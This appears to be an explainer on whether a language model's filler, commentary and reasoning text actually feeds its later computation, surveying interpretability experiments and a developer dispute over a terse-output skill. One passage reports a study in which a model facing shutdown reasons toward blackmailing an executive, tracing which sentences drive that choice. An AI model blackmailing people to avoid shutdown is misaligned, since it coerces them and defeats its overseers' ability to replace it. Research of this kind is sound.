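# Does a language model's seemingly unnecessary text help it reason?

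## How a language model's own text becomes its input

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do coding agents, which edit files and run programs for a user. Much of what these systems write is superfluous output, which here means text that a human reader could lose without losing information needed for the task. For example, they greet the user, repeat the request, announce the next step, write "wait" in the middle of a calculation, and end by summarizing what they wrote a few lines earlier.

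Text that seems unnecessary to a reader may still help the model, because whatever a model has written becomes part of the input it uses to compute the next word. A developer who cuts that text to save money or spare readers' patience may therefore also change how the model does the task. The size of the change depends on the kind of text and how the developer cuts it.

### One sentence, token by token

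Suppose a coding agent is writing "The test fails because the parser ignores leap years" and has reached "The test fails because the". The model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), depicts a transformer as a column of stacked blocks above each token, with 12 to 96 or more blocks per column. Each block, or layer, revises the vector it receives from below. At the top of the last token's column, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one, here "parser". This run from bottom to top is called a forward pass. The software then appends "parser" to the text,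 and the next forward pass processes it with the same table and layers as any word the user typed.

The vector that travels up a column is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at any height is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers below have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and what one layer writes there persists unless another layer cancels it. They also believe that the stream above one token, such as "because", often keeps room for information about other tokens.

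Information crosses from one column to another by attention. Each layer contains several attention heads working side by side, and each head makes three shorter vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, a head compares the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i:

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values:

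headᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, over all j ≤ i

An attention head at "parser" might put most of its weight on "fails", which would add the information that something is wrong with the parser to the column above "parser". The sum excludes positions after i.

That restriction makes the KV cache possible. Later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software computes these once, stores them, and reuses them for each new token. The tokens so far and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) fully determine the cache's contents, so the same model given the same tokens will produce the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences.

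### What a position hands on

In the example, the column above the second "the" passes two things to later columns. The word it outputs, "parser", becomes the input at the bottom of the next column, and every later column can use its keys and values.

The generated word carries little information, since it is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand, while the keys and values contain many numbers at each layer. But through the keys and values, later positions can use a result only in layers above the one that computed it. A result from layer 20, for example, is available from layer 21 up. A result that emerges only at the final layer can reach later positions only through the generated word.

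A model can therefore do useful computation at a token that carries little information itself, and experiments with verse show this clearly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and examined the newline character after it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens later. In the largest models of all three families they tried (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the probes predicted that word clearly better from the vectors at the newline than from those at the first word after it.

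A probe can show that information is present at a token, but not that the model uses it, so they also swapped the vector at the newline for one from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap at the most effective layer changed 63% of completions to the other rhyme, though with only five pairs of prompts the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect, and the models kept using the rhyme word itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported evidence of planning at the newline in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

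Evidence from ordinary prose is cruder. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal state at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from articles and punctuation marks and worst from nouns. They then deleted function words and punctuation from the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 35.1%. It fell to 40.3% when they deleted only those that GPT-4o classified as safe to remove. The odd, telegraphic English left by the deletions could account for some of the drop, and the deleted words came from the prompt, not from the model's own output. Setting a token's internal values to zero is a cleaner intervention because it leaves the wording unchanged. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that in some layers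 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, performance stayed high when only the question mark kept its values and dropped when only the question mark lost them.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations for why training would produce such columns, even though it scores each position on predicting the next token. Under "pre-caching", a position computes things because later positions will need them. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what its own next-token prediction requires, and the results happen to be useful at later positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested the difference on small transformers by blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier positions. The two-layer models then failed to learn a toy task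 that required finding which tokens most often followed "A", so breadcrumbs were not enough for that task. It is harder to establish how much each explanation contributes in large models writing English.

### The kinds of text in one piece of work

A tool call is a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program carries it out and pastes the result into the model's input. In this invented example, a user has asked the agent to repair a failing test in a calendar program. The agent finishes the job by producing the following output, in order.

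| Kind of text | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Test expects 29 February 2028. Could be the leap-year rule, could be the time zone. Look at the parser first. |
| Polite opener | Happy to help with this! |
| Restatement of the task | You'd like the calendar test to pass without any change to the test itself. |
| Commentary | I'll open the date parser to see how it handles February. |
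| Tool call | Open the parser file |
| Commentary | The test fails because the parser ignores leap years. I'll correct the rule and rerun the tests. |
| Tool calls | Edit the parser file; run the tests |
| Final answer | The test passes now. The parser had ignored leap years. |
| Final recap | To recap, I opened the parser, corrected the leap-year rule and reran the tests. |

The first row is a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. In this case, the text is in a separate section that the user does not see. The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that the reasoning in OpenAI's open-weight models is ordinary text between special marker tokens. Commentary is visible text that a model writes on the way to an answer, such as the notes between tool calls. OpenAI's *Compact a response* defines two labels that an assistant message can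 carry in the company's programming interface, "commentary" if the message is intermediate and "final_answer" if it completes the job. The labels apply to whole messages, so they do not separate a polite opener from a diagnosis in the same message, or a recap from the answer above it.

The example is close to real practice. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 includes a sample instruction to rephrase the user's goal, set out a plan, narrate each edit and finish with a summary. This is meant to help people follow a long piece of work. The makers of the code editor Cursor tested the model early and found that status updates and closing summaries disrupted their users' flow.

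The second piece of commentary is hard to classify. A reader could do without it, since the final answer gives the same diagnosis. But the edit comes directly after the words "ignores leap years", and the columns that produce the edit can use those words as input. If the edit would be worse without that sentence, then the sentence is part of the model's reasoning trace, the text that later computation uses to reach the result, even though it looks like a progress report. The opener has no such content. It could matter only as a cue to the style of what follows, or as a place to compute, like the filler tokens (such as rows of dots) that researchers insert on purpose.

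### Four ways to remove a sentence

Take that same sentence, "The test fails because the parser ignores leap years", and suppose a developer wants it gone.

The mildest option is to hide the sentence from the user. The application doesn't display it, but its tokens stay in the model's input, so the model makes the same edit it would have made otherwise. Hiding the sentence can change later output only if the user, not having seen it, types a different reply. Hidden reasoning works the same way while the model is writing. OpenAI notes that reasoning tokens take up space in the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, even though developers cannot see them.

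The sentence can also be deleted from the history before the next turn. OpenAI treats each text-generation request as independent, so earlier output reaches the model only if someone's software supplies it again. Deleting the sentence at this point can't alter the edit the agent has already made and reported, but it can change the reply to the user's next message, such as a question about whether the invoices have the same bug. It also changes the keys and values for everything after the gap, because that text now follows a different text, and the columns above the final answer lose whatever they had drawn from the missing sentence. An agent program that sends a new request after every tool result can also delete the sentence mid-task, and the deletion can then affect the rest of the task.

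Deployed systems do this routinely. For its open-weight models OpenAI advises developers, in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, to drop the reasoning from the history once a final message has followed it. Its hosted models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 keeps it. Its compaction service, which shortens long conversations, returns all the user's messages and a single compacted item in place of the rest. An edit can also take more with it than the developer meant. From GPT-6.2 on, rewriting something that stands before a piece of hidden reasoning makes the service discard that reasoning as well, so a comparison of the edited and unedited conversations would mix two removals. (Deleting a whole item does not by itself trigger this, and OpenAI separately asks developers to send the message labels back unchanged.)

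Prevention acts earlier, so the model never writes the sentence and has to make the edit without it. A developer can block tokens by setting their probability to zero when the software picks the next one. The forward passes up to the first blocked choice stay the same, but everything after it may differ, including the edit and all later turns. The model may still produce the same diagnosis in words that nobody thought to block. An instruction such as "do not narrate your steps" is easier to give, but its effect is harder to interpret because the instruction is itself text near the start of the input. Every later column can draw on it, including the columns of the hidden reasoning. If the edit then gets worse, the cause may be the missing sentence, or the instruction may have changed the work before the point where the sentence would have appeared. Some models also have a setting for length.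 OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that lower verbosity leaves the model's approach to reasoning mostly the same and can either improve or diminish the quality of the answer.

Last, a developer can train the model not to write the sentence, for example by rewarding it for going straight from one tool call to the next. This training changes the weights, which the model uses at every position. In toy tasks, Rofin and colleagues found that models represented a quantity at positions where the next token did not depend on it, partly because the same weights served positions where it did. They call this circuit sharing. Training against a sentence in one place can therefore alter the computation at the user's request, the hidden reasoning, and conversations in which the sentence would never have appeared. It may also teach the model to do the same work elsewhere, perhaps in the computation at the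 tool call. Comparing the model before and after such training therefore does not isolate the effect of removing the sentence.

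## The argument for leaving the text alone, and how to test it

Since a cut can reach further than the sentence it removes, some programmers conclude that developers should leave a model's text as it is. They usually state only part of the argument. In full it runs:

1. A model computes each new token from the tokens before it, including those it wrote itself.
2. Training adjusted the model's weights while the model was producing text of this kind, so its later computation may have come to depend on that text.
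3. A reader cannot tell from the words which passages the later computation uses.
4. Removing text that looks superfluous may therefore have effects that nobody foresaw.

The first premise is a fact about transformers. It also limits where harm can occur, because text can affect only what comes after it. The calendar agent writes its recap after finishing the edit, so if the user never replies, the recap can neither help nor harm the work.

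Training gives a model the opportunity to depend on its own text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that some training methods reward only the final answer, so the only constraint on the tokens before it is that they serve that answer. A phrase can then acquire a function that its English meaning does not suggest. But a model may also write a phrase for reasons unrelated to its later computation. If human raters liked friendly answers, for instance, training would have made "Happy to help with this!" more likely whether or not any later layer used it.

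There is good evidence for the third premise, at least in mathematics. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took a model's long solution to a competition geometry problem and had the model continue many times from each step, counting how often it reached its original answer. The solution contained two similar-looking remarks about a possible error, but only the second changed the chance of reaching that answer. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

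They then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, defined as those that shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points. The best general-purpose judge scored about a ninth of the noise ceiling, which is the score from using one half of the measurements to predict the other half. Specially trained judges did better, reaching roughly half the ceiling on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but only 10 to 20% of it on correct ones. So the text does carry some information about which steps matter, and the premise should read "cannot reliably tell". The premise is also less secure for a polite opener than for a step in a geometry proof, since nobody has shown that readers are equally bad at judging openers. And in the small model that they studied most closely, only 1.8% of steps mattered by this measure, which would be surprising if most of the text were necessary.

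The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weak. The premises establish only that the model may use the text, not that it does. The same premises would support a warning against adding a sentence or rewording the prompt, since those edits also change the input to everything that follows. The main reason to favor the unedited text is that the developer has already seen how the model performs with it. That is a reason to test a cut before relying on it, but not to expect the cut to do harm.

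Text can also influence a model's answers without improving them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought on eight multiple-choice tasks. With the chain of thought, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% on algebra word problems but fell from 71% to 66% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage.

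### The caveman dispute

Programmers argued about this in April 2026, after Julius Brussee released caveman, a "skill" (a file of instructions) that makes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, answer in clipped, primitive English. Hackaday's *So Expensive, A Caveman Can Do It* (2026) explained that most plans charge by the token, so a terser model costs less. The article's sample of ordinary output opens with "Sure! I'd be happy to help you with that" before addressing the user's bug. The user tosh posted *Caveman* to the discussion site Hacker News, and the thread drew more than 350 comments in about a day.

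One of the first objections, in the early comments reproduced on the reader site frontpage, came from a user called TeMPOraL, who wrote that for language models "tokens are units of thinking". TeMPOraL argued that a model can do only so much computation per token, so demanding concise answers makes it dumber, but acknowledged that the problem had eased once developers moved the chain of thought into a separate thinking mode. Another commenter, derefr, proposed that some of the final layers can work on what to say or on how to say it, but not both at once, so any imposed style would take capacity away from the content. The evidence was an observation from collaborative fiction, where a model kept to a character's voice less well when it had more facts to track, and derefr admitted to not having run the proper experiment. A third user, krackers, argued that a model needs little computation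 to produce filler, so the forward passes that produce it can work on something else.

These ideas predict different things, though people often conflate them. If the number of tokens is what counts, a row of dots should help as much as a courteous sentence. If style competes with content, an instruction to write in ornate Victorian prose should do damage too, even though it makes the answer longer. If easy words free up capacity, blocking them should hurt even when the prompt contains no instruction about style. The user jaccola asked why, if filler helped, people did not put "errr" into every prompt. Researchers have studied that question with filler tokens. Another user, raincole, wrote "Benchmark or nothing", but nobody in the exchange produced a measurement.

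Brussee replied, under the name JBrussee-2, that the critics were attacking a stronger claim than the project made. The skill trims preamble and filler from the visible answer and is not meant to reduce hidden reasoning. The trimmed text comes after the work is done, so the code stays the same. Brussee conceded that the advertised saving of about 75% came from preliminary testing, and cited research in which asking for brevity shortened answers without always harming them, though the effect depended on the task.

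This answers TeMPOraL well when the model does its work in hidden reasoning and writes visible text only at the end. But it doesn't show that the code stays the same, because in a long job the commentary between tool calls comes before the later edits, and the skill's instructions are in the input while the model reasons. The commenter hexaga similarly argued that every way of wording a task biases the output somehow, so we can't assume that a style instruction is neutral.

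The most practical suggestion came from krackers, who proposed keeping the filler and having a separate model write a summary without it. If the summary goes only to the user, this is the same as hiding the filler. The user has less to read, but the developer pays for both the full text and the summary. If the summary also replaces the original in the conversation history, the filler is deleted, and the earlier questions about deleting text apply again.

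### Tests that change the text

Showing that a model does use its text, not just that it may, requires changing the text and seeing what happens to the result. The simplest change is to cut off the end. Lanham and colleagues stopped each chain of thought after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. The complete chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems.

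Deleting a sentence from the middle gives results that are harder to interpret. Suppose an experimenter removes "The test fails because the parser ignores leap years" from the calendar job. The next sentence, "I'll correct the rule and rerun the tests", now refers to a rule that the agent's visible text has not mentioned, and the model may have seen few such gaps in training. Every later token also moves up by about ten places, and transformers take account of position when they compute attention. If the agent's edit gets worse, the gap or the shift in position could be the cause. If it does not, the model may still have been using the sentence, because the hidden reasoning had already raised the leap-year rule and the model could get the diagnosis from there. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this problem. Altering or deleting single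 reasoning steps while leaving the rest of the chain in place gave negative results, apparently because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

Replacing text with neutral text of the same length keeps later tokens roughly where they were. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier messages in a conversation with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original word count. The two versions had nearly the same effect, so the shorter history probably didn't explain their results, although matching the word count doesn't ensure the same number of tokens. But a paragraph that repeats "Acknowledged" forty times is a stranger input than a gap. When Lanham and colleagues replaced whole chains of thought with dots, the model's accuracy on some tasks fell slightly below its accuracy with no chain, and they suspected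 that such strings were rare in its training data. A drop after a replacement could therefore come from losing the old text or from adding the new text.

Paraphrasing the text avoids most of this strangeness, but it tests only whether the wording matters. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of a chain of thought and then let the original model finish it. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the benefit did not come from the particular phrasing. The test cannot show whether the content matters, since both versions contain it. Paraphrasing is useful for testing a suspected cue such as "wait", because one can check whether "let me look at that again" has the same effect. The paraphrasing model can spoil the comparison by dropping a detail or correcting a mistake.

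Randomness also affects the result whenever the model writes new text after an edit. Software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs from identical input can end differently. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their edits twice more at that setting, and only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. They had picked edits with large effects in the first run, so they were bound to include some whose effects were large by chance.

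Some failed conversations would succeed if they were rerun unchanged, so an experimenter who edits failed conversations and counts the successes would give the edit too much credit. To correct for this, the experimenter can regenerate the same stretch without the edit and compare the results. Li and colleagues ran this control on 40 conversations and still found an average gain from editing.

### Resampling from a given point

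Resampling turns this randomness into the measuring instrument. The experimenter keeps the text up to some point, has the model continue from there many times, and counts the outcomes. Write s for the text so far and a for the step that the model wrote next. V(s) is the probability of reaching a given result when the model continues freely from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability when it continues from s followed by a. Du and colleagues measure the importance of the step by its advantage, a quantity they take from reinforcement learning:

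A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In their main experiments, they estimated each probability from 50 continuations. In the geometry solution, the remark about point A had an advantage of about 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

The method is attractive because the model writes all the text itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, show how much that matters. They studied a scenario in which an AI system learns that it faces shutdown and can blackmail the executive responsible. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other reasoning had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. When a handmade edit changes nothing, the reason may be that it didn't fit the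 surrounding text.

Resampling compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written in its place, not with leaving the sentence out. Suppose that nearly all of 50 fresh continuations of the calendar job arrive at the leap-year diagnosis. The sentence then has an advantage of about zero, yet an agent that could not write the diagnosis at all might make a worse edit. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Each intermediate value is necessary to the written derivation but has zero advantage. Their figure of 1.8% is therefore the share of steps that changed the odds, and it doesn't show that the other 98.2% could be safely deleted.

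*Thought Anchors* (2025) calls sentences "overdetermined" when resampling keeps producing them in much the same form, and it counts only resamples that differ in meaning from the original. The idea may still return three sentences later, so Macar and colleagues resampled again each time it did, until it no longer appeared, and recorded how many attempts this took. Under this stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out as important to the blackmail decision, while those in which the model cited its own survival had almost no effect. All kinds of sentence had looked about equally important under the simpler measure.

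This method comes closest to what a developer does by preventing a kind of text, but it takes a lot of compute. If a model nearly always writes the same thing, there are few different samples to count. The runs in which an idea never returns may also be unusual in other ways.

### Tests that look inside the model

Activation patching changes a model's internal vectors but not the words, so it leaves no gap in the text and doesn't shift the position of any word. In a typical procedure, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one value with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that value carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The exchange of newline vectors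 in the couplet experiments was a test of this kind.

Putting values from a spoiled run into a good one tests whether a component is necessary, while putting good values into a spoiled run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose the agent can make the right edit if either its hidden reasoning or its visible commentary supplies the diagnosis. Spoiling only the commentary then changes nothing, so the commentary may look unused. But if the experimenter spoils both and restores only the commentary, the agent makes the right edit again. If the edit needs both sources, only the spoiling test reveals the commentary's role. Real models do have backup components, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which these compensated for about 70% of the loss when researchers disabled the original component.

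Patching has a problem similar to that of unnatural input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched internal states often lie outside the range the model produces on its own, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes misleading. The literature review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a demonstration that a patch can succeed by activating a dormant pathway the model does not ordinarily use, although researchers disagree about how common this is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to six billion parameters, that the choice of how to corrupt the input can also change the conclusion.

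Probes, like those in the couplet experiments, show only that information can be decoded from a model's internal state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state partway through its reasoning. On fairly easy exam questions, the probes were highly accurate from the start, long before another language model could find the answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the language model reading DeepSeek-R1's text improved at almost the same pace. A model can hold a correct answer early and still use later text to check it or keep it stable, so the probes' early accuracy on the easy questions doesn't show that most of the reasoning there was unnecessary. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In this study, simple probes on single tokens did no better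 than guessing, while probes that pooled many tokens succeeded on the same model.

The inference is credible in this case because Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident. That saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so the result does not carry over directly to an agent that has to write a program.

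A model can use text that isn't a truthful account of how it reached its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs those numbers to compute 42, but they do not explain how it does so. Another program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. The numbers it wrote would be false, but it would still get 42. Text can also be accurate but unused, like the calendar agent's recap, which comes too late to contribute to the edit. A developer deciding what to cut therefore needs to know whether later computation uses the text, while its truthfulness matters to people who monitor models for bad intentions.

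### How many tasks a test needs

Most developers will not patch activations. They will run the agent with and without the text and compare success rates, which is the right test for their purpose but a surprisingly blunt one. Suppose the agent completes 70% of its tasks and a cut lowers this to 67%. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power of the test), at the usual 5% significance level, and who gives each version its own random set of tasks, needs this many tasks per version:

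n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much individual results scatter. The divisor is the square of the difference, so halving the harm roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. With 500 tasks per version, the developer would detect this three-point fall only about one time in six, and would usually report seeing no drop. Even if both versions scored exactly 70%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from almost six points worse to almost six points better.

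Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. In the unpaired comparison, most of the scatter arises because some tasks are easier than others, and one version may happen to get more of the easy ones. In the paired comparison, only tasks that succeed with one version and fail with the other affect the difference. If 6% of tasks go from success to failure and 3% go the other way, the net loss is again three points. The middle bracket shrinks from 0.43 to about 0.09, and the developer needs roughly 780 tasks, each run both ways.

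How much pairing reduces the required sample depends on how many results change. In the pass-or-fail tasks that Li and colleagues studied, replacing earlier messages with "Acknowledged" turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures, out of 1,924 conversations. With 26% of results changing, detecting a net loss of three percentage points would take about 2,250 pairs. Some of those changes are random variation from regenerating the responses, which a developer can reduce by running each task several times under both conditions and comparing the averages. Reporting the two counts separately is also useful, because a developer who saw only the net gain of under six percentage points would not know that 195 conversations had changed from success to failure.

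## What later steps take from the content of earlier words

A model's text can most obviously help as written memory, where the model works out a result, writes it down, and reads it back later. Asked for 204 + 443, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B typically writes that 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644 and 644 + 3 = 647. At the second equals sign, the model only has to add 40 to a number already in the text. Without the written "604", it would have to do both additions in a single pass through its layers, adding 204 and 400 in the lower layers before adding 40 in higher ones, and on a long enough sum it would run out of layers. Writing "604" makes the result available from the first layer of a new pass, so every layer can use it.

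A sentence such as "I'll add the hundreds first" contains no result, but it may record a decision. Later tokens can follow that decision if the model could have done the sum in several ways, but the sentence probably changes nothing if the model always starts with the hundreds. The decision may also be recorded elsewhere. In the calendar job, the agent writes "I'll open the date parser to see how it handles February", then immediately writes the tool call that opens the parser file. After that, the call shows which file the agent chose, and the hidden reasoning already contains the date, so the announcement could help with little besides writing the call.

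Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested whether GPT-OSS-20B relies on the numbers it has written. They produced 256 chains of thought in the format the model uses for its hidden reasoning and changed one digit, so that "511 + 30 =" became "611 + 30 =". A model that relies on the written number should continue with 641. GPT-OSS-20B followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original answer. When they let the model continue writing, it pointed out and fixed the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they labeled by hand. In another 13%, it continued reasoning from the wrong number but still gave the right answer.

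The model may not need the written steps for three-digit sums, which are easy, and this could explain why its answers often didn't follow the altered ones. But the alteration may also have changed how the model worked. At one step, Kang and colleagues altered the internal vectors instead of the text. Changes in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original answer unchanged. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect a mismatch and the model then draws on other sources. If so, 39.3% understates how much the model relies on its sums when they are unaltered.

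*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes a fuller standard for judging whether the written text helps the model reason. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, equally long text without that content should help less, and the answer should form as the text is written, not before.

### Content against length

Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones can't show whether length helps, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition mathematics problems by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% among solutions of moderate length and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest tenth was only a few points below the peak.

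Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed this confound by comparing solutions that followed the same plan. They had each of 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired a shorter solution with one at least 1.5 times as long. A language model read versions with the numbers masked and judged whether the two plans matched. The 25 models wrote all the text themselves, so the comparison involved no unnatural edits. The text compared was the reasoning before the answer for reasoning models, and the answer itself for ordinary models, which reason there.

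On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, longer solutions from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than shorter ones, with a 95% interval from 1.0 points worse to no difference. Longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Other models built from the same base with the same recipe showed no gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the difference to a quirk of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill weights. Models without reasoning training showed no clear gain on MATH-500, but on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points and a very small Qwen model gained 4.6.

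Two solutions can follow the same plan and still differ in content, because the longer one may include an extra check. Wang and Reid had a language model label the additional text without knowing which solution was correct. Restatement and elaboration were about as common when the longer solution was correct as when it was wrong. Checks were more common when it was correct, both in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and in the independent reasoning models. A reader would skip most restatement, so this is fairly direct evidence that one kind of seemingly unnecessary text does little to help a model reach the correct answer. The result tells us less about the effect of heavy cuts, since even the shorter solution in each pair was complete.

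For tighter control, they also rewrote solutions in a concise and a wordy form. For a problem in which a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest, the concise version was a list of equations, while the wordy version described each event in a sentence and contained the same calculations. They masked the numbers, gave each version to a model along with the original question, and had it complete "The answer is". They used four models and eight benchmarks, which made 32 combinations. They checked that the versions were equivalent with an algorithm that compared the calculations, which worked only on the five mathematical benchmarks, and with a language model, which worked on all eight.

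The wordy version did better by at least one of the two methods in 25 of the 32 combinations, typically by one to four points when the language model did the checking. But about 21 would be expected by chance if wordiness had no effect and the two methods erred independently. Of the 20 combinations where both methods applied, both showed a gain in 12.

Some individual results are stronger. With the algorithmic check, all four models gained on GSM8K, by 2.1 to 6.9 points, and every interval excluded zero. With the language model as judge, one of those gains became a loss of 1.9 points. Outside mathematics, the results varied widely. On a coin-flip tracking task, wordiness lowered one Qwen model's score by 20.6 points and raised another's by 16.4.

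When Wang and Reid masked the numbers more aggressively, the wordy version's advantage grew by a median factor of 3.24 on four arithmetic benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, another set of word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. Much of the larger gap comes from damage to the concise version, because a list of equations without numbers is little more than a row of placeholders. In the toy problem, the wordy version still records that the boy bought some toys and gave others away. Wang and Reid treat the result as a stress test, but it does show that the prose around the numbers contains something the model can use.

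*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using activation patching. It copied internal vectors from single tokens in a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer an arithmetic problem directly. Vectors from verbs and names of things led to successful reasoning more often than vectors from numbers, which tended to produce short answers.

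Wang and Reid tested filler in a separate experiment from masking, with the numbers left in. They gave six models concise solutions to GSM8K problems, about 19 words long, and the same solutions padded to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, and only Mistral-7B clearly gained. Every model scored higher with a wordier solution of about 139 words than with the padded one, by 2 to 25 points. Both effects were small compared with the benefit of having the concise solution at all, which ranged from 5 to 73 points. In another test, cutting a model's own 300-word reasoning to about 27 words did not detectably lower accuracy, though with 300 problems the test could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

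In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on hidden reasoning. They recorded the reasoning of three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models on multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, put it back into the model's input, and made the model answer with a single letter. They then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, as a range over the models and the two benchmarks.

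| Text in the reasoning section | What it keeps of the original | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | The vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Reasoning about a different question | The style and structure | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | The length | −3.9 to +4.2 |

The large gain in the first row probably includes some copying, because a complete reasoning trace often states the answer near its end. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the text, which is consistent with copying. But it was already rising before then, and neither length alone nor resemblance to reasoning alone produced a gain nearly as large.

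Wrong content in earlier text lowers accuracy, as we would expect if models use what the text contains. When Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with an incorrect one, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense, models given a corrupted chain of reasoning did worse than models given none. Ballon and colleagues took a model's unfinished reasoning from cases where it had led to a wrong answer and gave it to other, mostly stronger models. On graduate-level science questions, when the second model received 80% of that reasoning and had to answer immediately, it gave the same wrong answer in 50 to 66% of cases. Letting it continue reasoning first lowered this to between 30 and 57%.

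### Which steps the answer depends on

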